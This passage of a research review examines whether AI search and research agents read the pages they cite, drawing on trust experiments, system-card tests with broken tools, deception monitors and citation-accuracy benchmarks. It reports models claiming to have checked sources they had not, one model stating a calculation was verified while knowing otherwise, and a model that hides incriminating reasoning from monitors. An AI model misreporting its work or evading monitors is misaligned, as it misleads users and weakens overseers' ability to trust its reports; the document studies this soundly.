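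People often break these rules too. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of scholars who cite a paper have read it. They studied misprints in reference lists, because when dozens of papers give the same wrong page number, most of their authors probably copied the reference from someone else's list. About 4,300 papers had cited one well-known physics article, and 196 of those citations contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. If each different misprint came from one author who had read the article, and the other authors copied it without reading, the share of readers is about 45/196, or 23%. A fuller model of how misprints spread gave the 20% estimate.

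The estimate measures copying, and someone can read an article carefully but still copy the reference to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury considered this objection and thought such cases were rare, but they did not measure them. The method also assumes that the fewer than 5% of citers whose references had misprints are typical of the rest, but careful readers may also be careful typists. The estimate is therefore a weak guide to how many scholars read what they cite. Still, people find the estimate embarrassing only because they expect a citation to mean that the author has read the work.

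### How citations affect trust

Readers might not hold AI agents to the same standard, but experiments show that citations make them trust AI answers more. In the abstract of *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral describe a randomised experiment on a large, representative US sample. On average, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search. Adding links and citations raised their trust, even when the links and citations were wrong or invented. People who trusted the AI more also spent less time evaluating its results.

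Ding and colleagues reported a similar effect in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). They showed participants a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found problems or because sceptical people check more.

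Both experiments suggest that citations reassure readers who don't follow them, but neither shows why. Readers may believe that the AI read the pages, or they may reason that a system offering links they can check has less to hide. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell some participants which pages the agent had opened and see whether their trust changed.

The cited publisher's name may add to the effect. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* quotes a BBC report that audiences are more likely to trust an answer citing a brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. An agent that has seen only a headline can still cite the publisher and gain that trust.

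Li and Aral's results also give companies a reason not to disclose that an agent has read only a snippet of a page. When the AI search displayed a confidence level for its conclusions, participants became less willing to trust and share the information, even when the level was high. Disclosing that the agent had read only a snippet might have the same effect, though Li and Aral did not test this.

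### What models do when the tools are broken

The best evidence on whether models admit that they couldn't read something comes from tests that deliberately break their tools. OpenAI has published results from such tests in its system cards, the safety-testing documents it releases with new models. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took".

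For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI gave models questions that required web browsing, but with the browsing tool switched off or returning errors. It also gave them questions about charts, from a set called CharXiv, with all the charts removed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, reports the same two tests for GPT-5.2.

| Card | Model | Deceptive when browsing fails | Deceptive when the image is missing |
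|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3 | 61% | 87% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 11% | 9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 9.4% | 34% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 9.1% | 54%, or 89% with strict rules for the output |

Training probably explains much of the drop from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks, including some with broken tools, that it could not complete, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. Earlier training may have had the opposite effect. According to OpenAI, models can learn to be overconfident or to trick graders, because an attempt that appears successful earns a high reward.

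The lesson did not fully carry over to later models. GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing charts much more often than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI found was partly because prompts included instructions such as "Only output an integer", leaving no room to mention that the chart was missing. The same might happen in research reports if a prompt demands a citation for every claim and leaves no place to say that a page failed to load. But even with looser instructions, GPT-5.2 answered the missing-chart questions 54% of the time. The jump from GPT-5's 9% to GPT-5.1's 34% is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have graded the answers differently for the two system cards. The December test counted any attempt at an answer.

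OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test, in which a task would normally need a search but the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final message does not acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

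No model can fail more than 100% of the time, so these ratios mean that Astra failed at most 10% of the time, GPT-6 Sol at most about 6% and GPT-6 Luna at most a little over a third. The actual rates could be far lower. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour.

The older models in this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, left 80% of their cited pages unopened in the study by Singha Roy and colleagues. The newer models seem much more likely to say when a search tool is unavailable, but that doesn't show that they disclose unopened pages. When every search fails, the agent has no results to write from and an obvious reason to tell the user. In ordinary research, perhaps three pages out of thirty fail, and the agent still has their snippets. None of these tests measures whether the agent tells the user about those three pages. An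 agent also can't report a failure that its software doesn't show it, for instance when a fetch returns a login form but is marked as successful.

OpenAI appears to be still working on the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

### Deception in everyday use

Broken-tool tests are deliberately hard, so OpenAI also estimates how often its models deceive users in ordinary conversations. Another model reads the chain of thought, the text a model produces while reasoning towards an answer, and flags signs of deception. This monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In later samples, it flagged 7.7% of GPT-5.1's and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. The flagged behaviour includes lying about which tools the model ran or what they returned, and inventing citations.

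The monitor would probably miss most citations to pages the model never opened. If a model cites a search result without thinking about whether it has read the page, its reasoning contains nothing for the monitor to flag. Even with a rate of 1.6%, the share of citations to unread pages could therefore be much larger.

OpenAI found that GPT-5 was worse than o3 in only one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI notes that in many of those cases there was no relevant source to cite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a category called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" for a behaviour that OpenAI had seen in GPT-5.1 and classes as deceptive.

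For more recent system cards, OpenAI predicts changes in a model's behavior before release by having the new model rewrite the last answer in real conversations and grading the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of deception were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that Sol will misrepresent what work it has completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. Both figures are relative reductions, and the method doesn't separately measure claims to have read a page.

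### PaperAsk

Independent researchers have tested models whose tools work but may not deliver the whole document. In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) typed questions about scientific papers into the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. In one task, they gave the model the title and web address of a freely available paper and asked for the last sentence of the introduction, the number of figures and tables, one figure caption and one table caption.

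GPT-5 got at least one item wrong for 73% of the 140 papers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 91%. The main error was returning text from the abstract instead of the introduction. Wu and colleagues point out that abstracts often appear in search snippets, which makes them easier for the model to reach. Some incorrect captions came from other web pages, such as pages discussing the paper.

The models rarely said that they were using a different source. Asked about the conference version of the paper "Attention Is All You Need", GPT-5 replied, "I checked the NIPS version." It then reported four tables and gave the caption of the fourth. The conference version has only three tables, and the caption comes from another version of the paper. A user who believed that GPT-5 had checked the conference version would have had no reason to doubt these details.

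In another case, GPT-4o listed a paper as a match for a topic because the title shared some keywords, but did not indicate that it hadn't checked the content. When the researchers told it to search the content and verify, it replied that the paper did not fit and found a better one.

GPT-5 and Gemini also failed in different ways when asked for references to ten papers at once. GPT-5 returned an incomplete list in 66% of cases, which is less useful but lets the user see what is missing. Gemini always returned ten references, but 35% of its responses included made-up identifiers that led to different papers. Gemini still got the whole list right more often, in 52% of cases compared with 22% for GPT-5.

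Wu and colleagues then repeated the extraction task through OpenAI's developer interface, where they could choose the tools. One design used OpenAI's built-in search tool, which both finds pages and collects their text. The other used separate tools, one that returned five snippets with their web addresses and one that fetched a whole page. Each agent could make up to ten tool calls. The researchers recorded whether it got every item right, made an error, admitted failure or ran out of calls.

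| Outcome, across both tool designs | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 88–92% | 39–51% |
| Wrong answer | 7–9% | 23–47% |
| Admitted failure | At most 5%, including runs that ran out of calls | 14–23% |

Separate search and fetch tools raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-5. The choice of model made a bigger difference. GPT-5 was right far more often, but when it wasn't, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to admit failure. GPT-4o admitted failure more often, mainly because it failed so much more.

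GPT-5's error rate was also much lower in the second experiment than on the ChatGPT website. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the website's shallower searches and tighter limits on reasoning, since the agents in the experiment took three to five times as long. A model's behaviour in a developer test may be a poor guide to what users of the consumer product see. Newer models may also do better than those tested.

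### Eight search tools in 2025

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a larger test of consumer products in February 2025. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results.

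The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They seldom expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled low confidence only 15 times and never declined to answer. The exception was Microsoft's Copilot, which declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

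Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so the researchers expected the tools to decline to answer about their articles. Many answered anyway, sometimes correctly. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to access. It may have ignored the block or found the text quoted elsewhere, and users could not tell which.

The test is now mainly of historical interest. The products have changed, the task was unusual, and the researchers ran each query only once. They measured whether the tools reported that they couldn't find an article, but not which pages the tools had opened. OpenAI's broken-tool results suggest that its models have since become more likely to disclose complete failures, but those results don't cover the other companies in the test.

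In a related problem that has persisted, an assistant doesn't search at all and gives no sign of this. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) discusses a test by Wired hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. Perplexity also got it wrong, and said the premise was "not supported by credible reporting", which sounds to a reader like the result of a search. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. These tests cover one news event, so they don't show how common the problem is.

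### What products show their users

A product could prevent some of this confusion by showing, beside each source, how much of it the agent saw. But the citation formats that OpenAI and Anthropic document for developers have no field for this. Anthropic's citations include a short quotation, which proves only that the model received those words. A developer who displayed OpenAI's list of "consulted" sources could mislead readers, because the list can include pages that the agent never opened.

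Information about which cited pages an agent opened often exists, even when the report leaves it out. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode sends a running record to the browser, and a determined user could work out from it which cited pages the agent had opened. Few readers will do so, and anyone who receives only the finished report can't. *SearchSwarm* comes closest to visibly labeling unopened pages, with its "(search snippet)" mark, but it is a research system.

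### Omission or deception?

By itself, a citation to a page the agent did not open shows only that the agent left something out. To call the citation deceptive, an auditor needs to know what the agent claimed in the report about its work, what it did and, ideally, what it knew.

| What the evidence shows | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| The report cites a page that the agent did not open, and does not describe how the agent used it | An omission |
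| The agent received an error when it tried to open the page, and the report cites the page without mentioning this | A more serious omission, because the agent had the information |
| The report states that the agent read the page, and a complete log shows that it did not | A false statement about the agent's actions, which is deception under OpenAI's definition |
| The same, and the agent's reasoning shows that it knew it had not read the page | Deception in the ordinary sense |

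Most of the unopened citations that Singha Roy and colleagues counted belong in the first row, as far as their figures show. The prompt did not ask the OpenAI and Claude models to open the pages they cited or to say which ones they had opened. Readers may well get the wrong impression, but the count is not evidence that the models were trying to mislead them.

GPT-5's remark that it had checked the conference version might belong in the third row. However, Wu and colleagues used the ChatGPT website and had no complete log. GPT-5 might have opened the right version and confused it with another. If so, it did check, and only its answer was wrong.

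Some people would reserve the word "deception" for cases with intent. An essay credited to Claude, which Hetzscholdt (2026) published in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, takes this view. According to the essay, a summary of a missing document makes a false claim about the model's own process by implying that the model read it, but the model isn't lying because it has no belief about the file. That may be right when an upload fails without warning. It is less convincing when the tool has returned an error, because the model then has the information it needs to tell the user that the document is missing.

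A model's recorded reasoning can sometimes establish what it knew. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although OpenAI's monitor found that the model knew this was untrue. The claim concerned a calculation rather than a web page, but the case meets even the strict definition.

Other cases are less clear. In tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised that a tool was unavailable. In its reasoning, it treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or even planned to disclose the problem, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as if the work had succeeded. The user gets the same false report from both models, but only GPT-5.5's reasoning shows a plan to mislead.

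Reasoning records are also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Finding no sign of deception in Astra's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it would be for Sol. An auditor can compare the report with the tool log without relying on the model's reasoning, but only when the report includes a statement about what the agent read.

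## Are reports less accurate when agents work from search results?

Reports are probably less accurate when agents work from search results, but having the full text helps only a little unless the model also keeps to what the text supports. In the most direct experiment so far, two models overstated their conclusions slightly less when they had the full text of the sources they cited, and much less when the researchers also told them to keep to the evidence. On questions with short factual answers, a few well-chosen passages can work better than whole pages.

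### Scoring overstated conclusions

An agent can draw too strong a conclusion from its findings even when a source supports each finding. Checking one sentence against one source can miss this, so Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore, a score for whole conclusions.

1. A language model copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with any caveats the report attached to them.
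2. Two agents go through the full text of every document the report cites. One collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other collects evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model lists the topics in those documents that bear on the conclusion.
4. It sorts the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point can be compared.
5. GPT-5 reads the conclusion and the sorted evidence, and decides how much the conclusion would have to change to represent that evidence fairly.

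| Score | Change needed | What is wrong with the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing that matters. It is a reasonable compression |
| 2 | Add a caveat | It leaves out a minor condition or exception |
| 3 | Revise its scope, comparison or certainty | It leaves out an important qualification |
| 4 | Narrow it substantially, or make it mixed | It gives a clear verdict where the evidence is divided |
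| 5 | Replace it | The evidence never establishes it |

One question in the study was how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. A report written from web search results concluded that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The report scored 4 because the documents it cited also contained evidence that freezing works. Another report, written from the full documents with instructions to be careful, listed freezing as one of several workable methods and scored 1.

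The score compares a conclusion only with the documents the report cites. An agent that cites three one-sided papers and summarises them fairly can score 1 even if the rest of the literature contradicts them.

To test the score, two of the researchers rated 73 conclusions by hand without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first rater almost as often, giving the same score for 56% of conclusions and a score within one point for 93%. It was less reliable at identifying serious cases. The first rater gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high.

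GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. The 73 conclusions came from three systems, and the first rater's average was 1.96 for Luna, 2.16 for DR Tulu and 2.71 for Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5's averages for the same conclusions were 1.71, 2.60 and 3.04. The order is the same, but the gap between Luna and DR Tulu is more than four times as large. Two other models also ranked the systems in this order, though they scored more harshly and agreed with the raters much less. The score is therefore better for ranking two sets of reports by how much they overstate than for measuring the difference between them.

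### Full documents and careful instructions

Singha Roy and colleagues then tested whether full text reduces smoothing. They took 61 questions that Luna and Sonnet 5 had already answered from web search and had each model write its report again. In some runs, they switched off web search and included in the prompt the full text of the documents the model had originally cited. In some, they added instructions to state the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger one, and admit when the sources did not support a conclusion.

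The table gives the mean score and, in brackets, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher.

| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.95 (29%) | 2.54 (61%) |
| Web search and careful instructions | 1.88 (26%) | 2.23 (44%) |
| Full documents | 1.80 (23%) | 2.38 (51%) |
| Full documents and careful instructions | 1.52 (12%) | 1.78 (25%) |

Giving the models full documents alone made a small difference. Chance could explain some of that difference, because the 95% confidence intervals with and without the documents overlap for both models. Instructions alone helped Luna little and Sonnet 5 more. Together, the two changes cut the share of seriously overstated conclusions by more than half for both models.

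Providing both documents and instructions also has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Luna's mean fell by 0.15 with documents and 0.07 with instructions, but by 0.43 with both. Sonnet 5's fell by 0.16 with documents, 0.31 with instructions and 0.76 with both. This is probably because a model can only state the limits of a result if it has seen them, and often doesn't state them unless asked. In a report on using AI with private hospital data, Luna recommended the same layered set of safeguards in all three versions that the paper prints. The versions from web search and from full documents both scored 3. The version with documents and instructions scored 1, because Luna added that the documents did not show that the safeguards remove the technical or legal barriers.

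Reports based on full documents were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals, so the improvement did not come from writing less. They did have slightly fewer main conclusions.

A separate experiment measured the overall quality of reports. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their web-search drafts without searching again, and GPT-5 marked the results using schemes that experts had written for the questions.

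| Material for the revision | Change in Luna's score (draft: 68.3) | Change in Sonnet 5's score (draft: 64.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Full text of the cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Evidence collected for the smoothing score | +4.4 | +12.0 |

Revision without new material barely helped, so the gains came from the added text rather than from a second attempt. Some of the gains may reflect length, since the revisions with sources were at least twice as long as the drafts and had more room to cover what the experts wanted. But the revisions without sources were also at least 50% longer than the drafts, and they barely improved.

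The collected evidence worked at least as well as the full documents and was only a tenth to a fifth as long. A model can therefore improve a report without receiving every page in full. But the agents that collected the evidence had read the full documents, and one agent was looking for reasons to doubt the conclusions.

### Would opening more pages have the same effect?

In these experiments, researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the right documents, which were complete and available to the models as they wrote. The experiments did not test an agent that chooses which pages to open. Such an agent has to decide which pages are worth opening, may get an error or only the first 900 words of a page, and must retain what it read while it continues searching.

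The prompts also differed in what evidence they allowed. With the documents, the models were told to use them as "the ONLY evidence". The web-search prompt asked for claims grounded in retrieved sources but did not rule out other knowledge. Restricting the models to the documents may account for some of the improvement. The scoring agents used the same documents, so the models had all the evidence against which GPT-5 would judge them. That fairly tests how well a model reads its own sources, but an agent that read other pages might learn just as much about the topic and score worse.

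On the ResearcherBench questions, a comparison of the original systems gives little support to the idea that opening more pages means less smoothing.

| System | Cited pages opened | Mean smoothing score | Conclusions scoring 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 28% | 1.93 | 27% |
| Luna | 19% | 1.95 | 29% |
| Opus 5.5 | 1% | 2.36 | 52% |
| QUEST | 74% | 2.50 | 55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2% | 2.52 | 60% |
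| DR Tulu | 0.5% | 2.57 | 61% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Unknown | 3.27 | 93% |

The table is only weak evidence that opening pages reduces smoothing. Sol and Luna opened a larger share of their cited pages than the Claude models and DR Tulu, and smoothed less. But QUEST opened by far the largest share and smoothed about as much as Sonnet 5 and DR Tulu, which opened almost none. QUEST also had the least material to condense, with about ten documents per report. The systems run on different models, and the Claude models may have received long passages from their encrypted search results.

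QUEST's results lean the expected way, with its mean score across the four sets of questions worsening from 2.50 to 2.88 as the share of cited pages it opened fell from 74% to 29%. Luna's results lean the other way, since it opened the largest share on ResearcherBench, where its score was worst. With four points per system and different questions in each set, neither pattern is strong evidence.

QUEST may smooth heavily because it receives only extracts that fit its stated goal, which can easily leave out text that complicates the answer. The evidence collected for the smoothing score was also short, but its collectors searched for objections as well as support, which may be why it was so useful in the revision experiment. This explanation is untested, and QUEST's underlying model could instead be worse at writing careful conclusions.

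### More text from each source

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small Qwen3 model that runs on a laptop write cited summaries on 63 research questions, each taken from a real paper. The model's sources came either from a search or from an ideal list, made up of the works that paper had cited. Chaganti cut each source to one of four lengths and measured how many of the model's cited claims the sources supported.

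| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, sources found by search | Claims supported, ideal sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters, a range that includes Luna's median snippet length of 585. If larger models behave similarly, an agent could make fewer unsupported claims with snippets a few sentences longer. But Luna is much more capable than this model, and its snippets are extracts that a search tool chose, so the same number of characters might be more useful. Support also rose with length when a second model did the scoring.

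Even with extracts of 1,500 characters per source, about four in ten claims lacked support. Longer extracts also didn't help the model cite the right papers. With sources found by search, it cited about 40% of the ideal papers at every extract length, because the search had missed most of the others.

### When short extracts work better

More text does not always help. Chaganti cites a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues that found citations got worse when full pages replaced hand-picked snippets. Extracts also did better in several tests on questions with short answers, though the tests differ in what they compare.

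For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents for 830 difficult questions, so that they could change one part of an agent at a time. The documents average more than 5,000 words, but the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each (fewer than 400 words). For 86.5% of the questions, at least one relevant document had the answer within those 512 tokens. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did with different tools.

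| What GPT-4.1 had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, with the start of each document | 14.6% |
| A better search engine, with the start of each document | 35.4% |
| The better search engine and a tool for opening full documents | 43.6% |
| All the documents that human checkers had marked as evidence | 93.5% |

The tool for opening documents raised accuracy by eight percentage points, although GPT-4.1 used it less than twice per question. Better search raised accuracy by 21 points. For these questions, finding the right document matters more than reading it to the end, and an agent gains little from opening the wrong pages. GPT-5 answered 70% of the questions correctly with the better search engine and no way to open a document.

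The tool for opening documents helped a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, much less. Its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 11.7%, and it opened a document for at most about one question in four. It could use full documents, since it answered 83% of the questions correctly when given all the marked evidence. Its main weakness was searching and deciding what to open.

Length matters as well as content, because irrelevant text can distract a model. In *Semantics Delivery Network*, Hua and Xiao (2026) asked a model 600 questions, giving it the same number of tokens as whole pages, search snippets or passages chosen for the question. When the total was between 256 and 6,144 tokens, the model scored 3.5 to 8.2 percentage points higher with passages of about 100 to 256 tokens than with whole pages. The passages also beat search snippets at every length tested. Above 8,000 tokens the gap narrowed, since the model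 usually had most of the relevant evidence in any form.

This result supports selecting text carefully, but it gives little support to working from ordinary search results, which did worse than the selected passages. Software has to obtain a page and compare its parts before it can choose those passages. The same is true of the snippets in *CORE*, where the agent can also ask for more of the surrounding text. Hua and Xiao are proposing a network that would deliver passages instead of pages, so the result favours their own design.

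Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, tested 25-word snippets in their system, Sieve. Each search result shows a page's title, its section headings and a snippet chosen for the query, and the agent can then fetch a single section. When the researchers removed only the snippets, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points across three sets of questions, even though the agent made more calls to the model.

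The snippets helped in this experiment because the agent used them to choose which sections to read. A heading gives a section's topic, but 25 words from the text can show whether the section is likely to contain the answer. The experiment supports using snippets to decide what to open, but it did not test whether an agent can answer without opening anything.

In the same study, an agent that received every search result in full did worse than one that saw short results and chose which pages to open. On the hardest set of questions, the agent with full results answered 13.6% correctly and took in 142,000 tokens per question, while the other answered 34.7% correctly with less than half as much text.

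However, fetching single sections was not clearly better than opening whole pages. Sieve's gains came partly from a more precise search language that filters out unsuitable pages. Without it, agents that opened whole pages were more accurate in six of nine comparisons than agents that fetched sections, though most differences were small.

All these tests use questions with right or wrong answers, so they are a weaker guide to the accuracy of reports that weigh evidence. In the invented migraine trial, a search for the average benefit might well miss the paragraph on aura, even if the software is very good at choosing passages that match the query.

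### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

If agents write from snippets, they would probably cite pages on the right topic but get the details wrong. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. The researchers downloaded each cited page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim's facts.

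| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports something similar for three open models that answered unsolved questions in biomedicine. Of 4,649 citations to real papers and trials, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% pointed to the wrong paper.

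A title and a snippet are usually enough for an agent to pick a relevant page, but often not enough to get a number or a condition right. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in *PaperAsk*, where models asked for a sentence from a paper's introduction often returned text from its abstract instead. So Onweller and colleagues' results fit the idea that agents cite pages they have barely seen. But the team did not record which pages the models opened, and a model that read every page and then mixed up its notes would produce the same results.

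Their second experiment complicates the picture. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to different numbers of tool calls and checked the facts again.

| Most tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues think the models became overloaded with information. Another possibility is that the extra calls were mostly searches, which gave the models more snippets to cite without more pages to read. Longer runs may also lead to more detailed claims that are harder to support. Counts of searches and page openings would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include them.

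Mistakes in writing could account for much of the problem. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* found that only 3.8% of the snippets agents had copied from pages in one system, and 6.4% in another, lost context they needed. Mistakes were far more common where agents combined several sources into notes, with a rate of 71% for the agents that wrote AI-Q's research notes. However, the snippet test checks whether the full page supports the snippet, so the snippet from the migraine trial would pass even though it leaves out the reason its average misleads.

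The way researchers check citations can also make reports look less well supported than they are. The software in *Cited but Not Verified* applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not be meant to cover all of them. The software also counts a claim as unsupported if the scoring model is uncertain. The model that judged relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The paper mentions no such limit for the factual check, but a limit there would make any fact found only further down the page look unsupported.

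Cutting evidence short when checking citations can even reverse a result. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared answers based on retrieved passages with answers based on a wiki written by a language model. At first, the scoring model found support for 19% of the cited claims based on passages and 40% of those based on the wiki. But the software had cut short the evidence for almost all the passage-based claims and none of the wiki-based ones. With complete evidence, the figures were 54% and 42%. An auditor who sees only part of a page can therefore make the same mistake as an agent that does.

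### Opened and unopened citations compared

The clearest test would compare how often opened and unopened pages support the claims that cite them in the same set of reports. No published study appears to have done this. Singha Roy and colleagues had much of the necessary data, including tool logs and the full text of the cited documents. They could also have compared smoothing scores between the 20 Luna reports with at least one opened source and the 45 with none, but they do not report these scores separately.

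*The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) includes a small pilot on a related distinction. A reviewer sorted an AI system's citations by whether the system had retrieved the cited source directly or taken the claim from another source that mentioned it. The cited source fully supported the claim for 6 of 12 direct citations and 2 of 20 relayed ones. The reviewer had not inspected the source for five of the relayed citations, so the fairer figure is 2 of 15. The pilot had few citations and only one reviewer, so it is little more than a reason to run a proper study.

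Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) provide better evidence in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They asked models about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. In one example, they asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly confirmed the claim with a link to PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier.

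In the main experiment, seven model set-ups received the same ten search results for each fact, which always included a page with the current answer. The models could answer right away or open pages first.

| Outcome | The model opened no page | It opened a page but did not cite it | It opened a page and cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was out of date | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) | 17 of 990 (1.7%) | 8 of 632 (1.3%) |
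| A cited page contradicted the answer | 62 of 962 (6.4%) | 11 of 683 (1.6%) | 29 of 1,258 (2.3%) |

Answers based on search snippets were about five times as likely to be out of date as answers that cited an opened page, and nearly three times as likely to cite a page that contradicted them. Most snippet-based answers still had neither problem. In sport, the open models gave an outdated answer 20.2% of the time from snippets and 2.1% of the time when they cited an opened page.

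Part of the gap comes from mixing strong and weak models. Qwen3-8B opened no page in 76% of its searches and had the highest rate of contradicted citations, at 9.4%, compared with 10% and 1.0% for Luna. The snippet column therefore contains many answers from a model that makes more mistakes anyway. A bias in the other direction is also possible, since a model may open pages mainly when a question looks difficult.

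Luna was tested in two settings, so its results can be compared without differences between models, though the search tools and results differed. With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches, and 2.6% of its answers had a contradicted citation. With the fixed results, it opened no page in 10% of its searches, and 1.0% of its answers had a contradicted citation. Its accuracy on direct questions was about the same, at 93.5% with OpenAI's tool and 91.8% with the fixed results. Opening pages more often therefore went with fewer contradicted citations but not with more correct answers.

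Walters and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on outdated claims about sport. They compared models that were given a Wikipedia page in the prompt with models that had to find the same page among the search results.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim when it had to find the page | Accepted it with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
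| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

gemma-4-31b had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures. As in the smoothing experiment, the researchers supplied the text, but here supplying it made a large difference even without instructions to be careful. The answer was usually in the first line of the page, and the model only had to repeat it. Weighing ten papers that disagree is much harder, even with the same access to the text.

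Even when given the correct page, Qwen3-8B still accepted half as many outdated claims as it did without it. To find out why, Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal calculations in a similar task, where the prompt named a player's old club and included a page with the new one. Language models process text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which club the model favoured at each layer. When it failed, the model favoured the new club in some of the upper layers but switched to the old one just before answering.

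## What would make agents read pages before citing them?

The most direct remedy is a *citation gate*, a rule in the software that rejects citations to pages that fail a set condition. The software can apply this rule using the tool log it already keeps. The loosest gates block invented sources but still allow citations to pages the agent hasn't read.

### From "a tool returned it" to "the agent quoted it"

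The loosest gate accepts any source that appeared in a tool's output. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* sets this condition by letting the agent cite any snippet a search returned. Romero and Karypis (2026), in *Wayfinder*, enforce it in code for a different purpose. Their system remembers which of an organisation's resources, such as email, chats or a wiki, held the answers to earlier questions. It stores only the documents in this set:

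*C* = {*d* : id(*d*) ∈ *I* and *d* ∈ *D*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>2</sub> ∪ …}

Here *I* is the set of document IDs the agent cited, and *D<sub>k</sub>* is the set of documents its *k*-th tool call returned. An invented document fails the check because no tool returned it, but a document the agent saw only in search results passes. Wayfinder's gate also controls only what the system saves to memory, so an invented citation can still reach the user.

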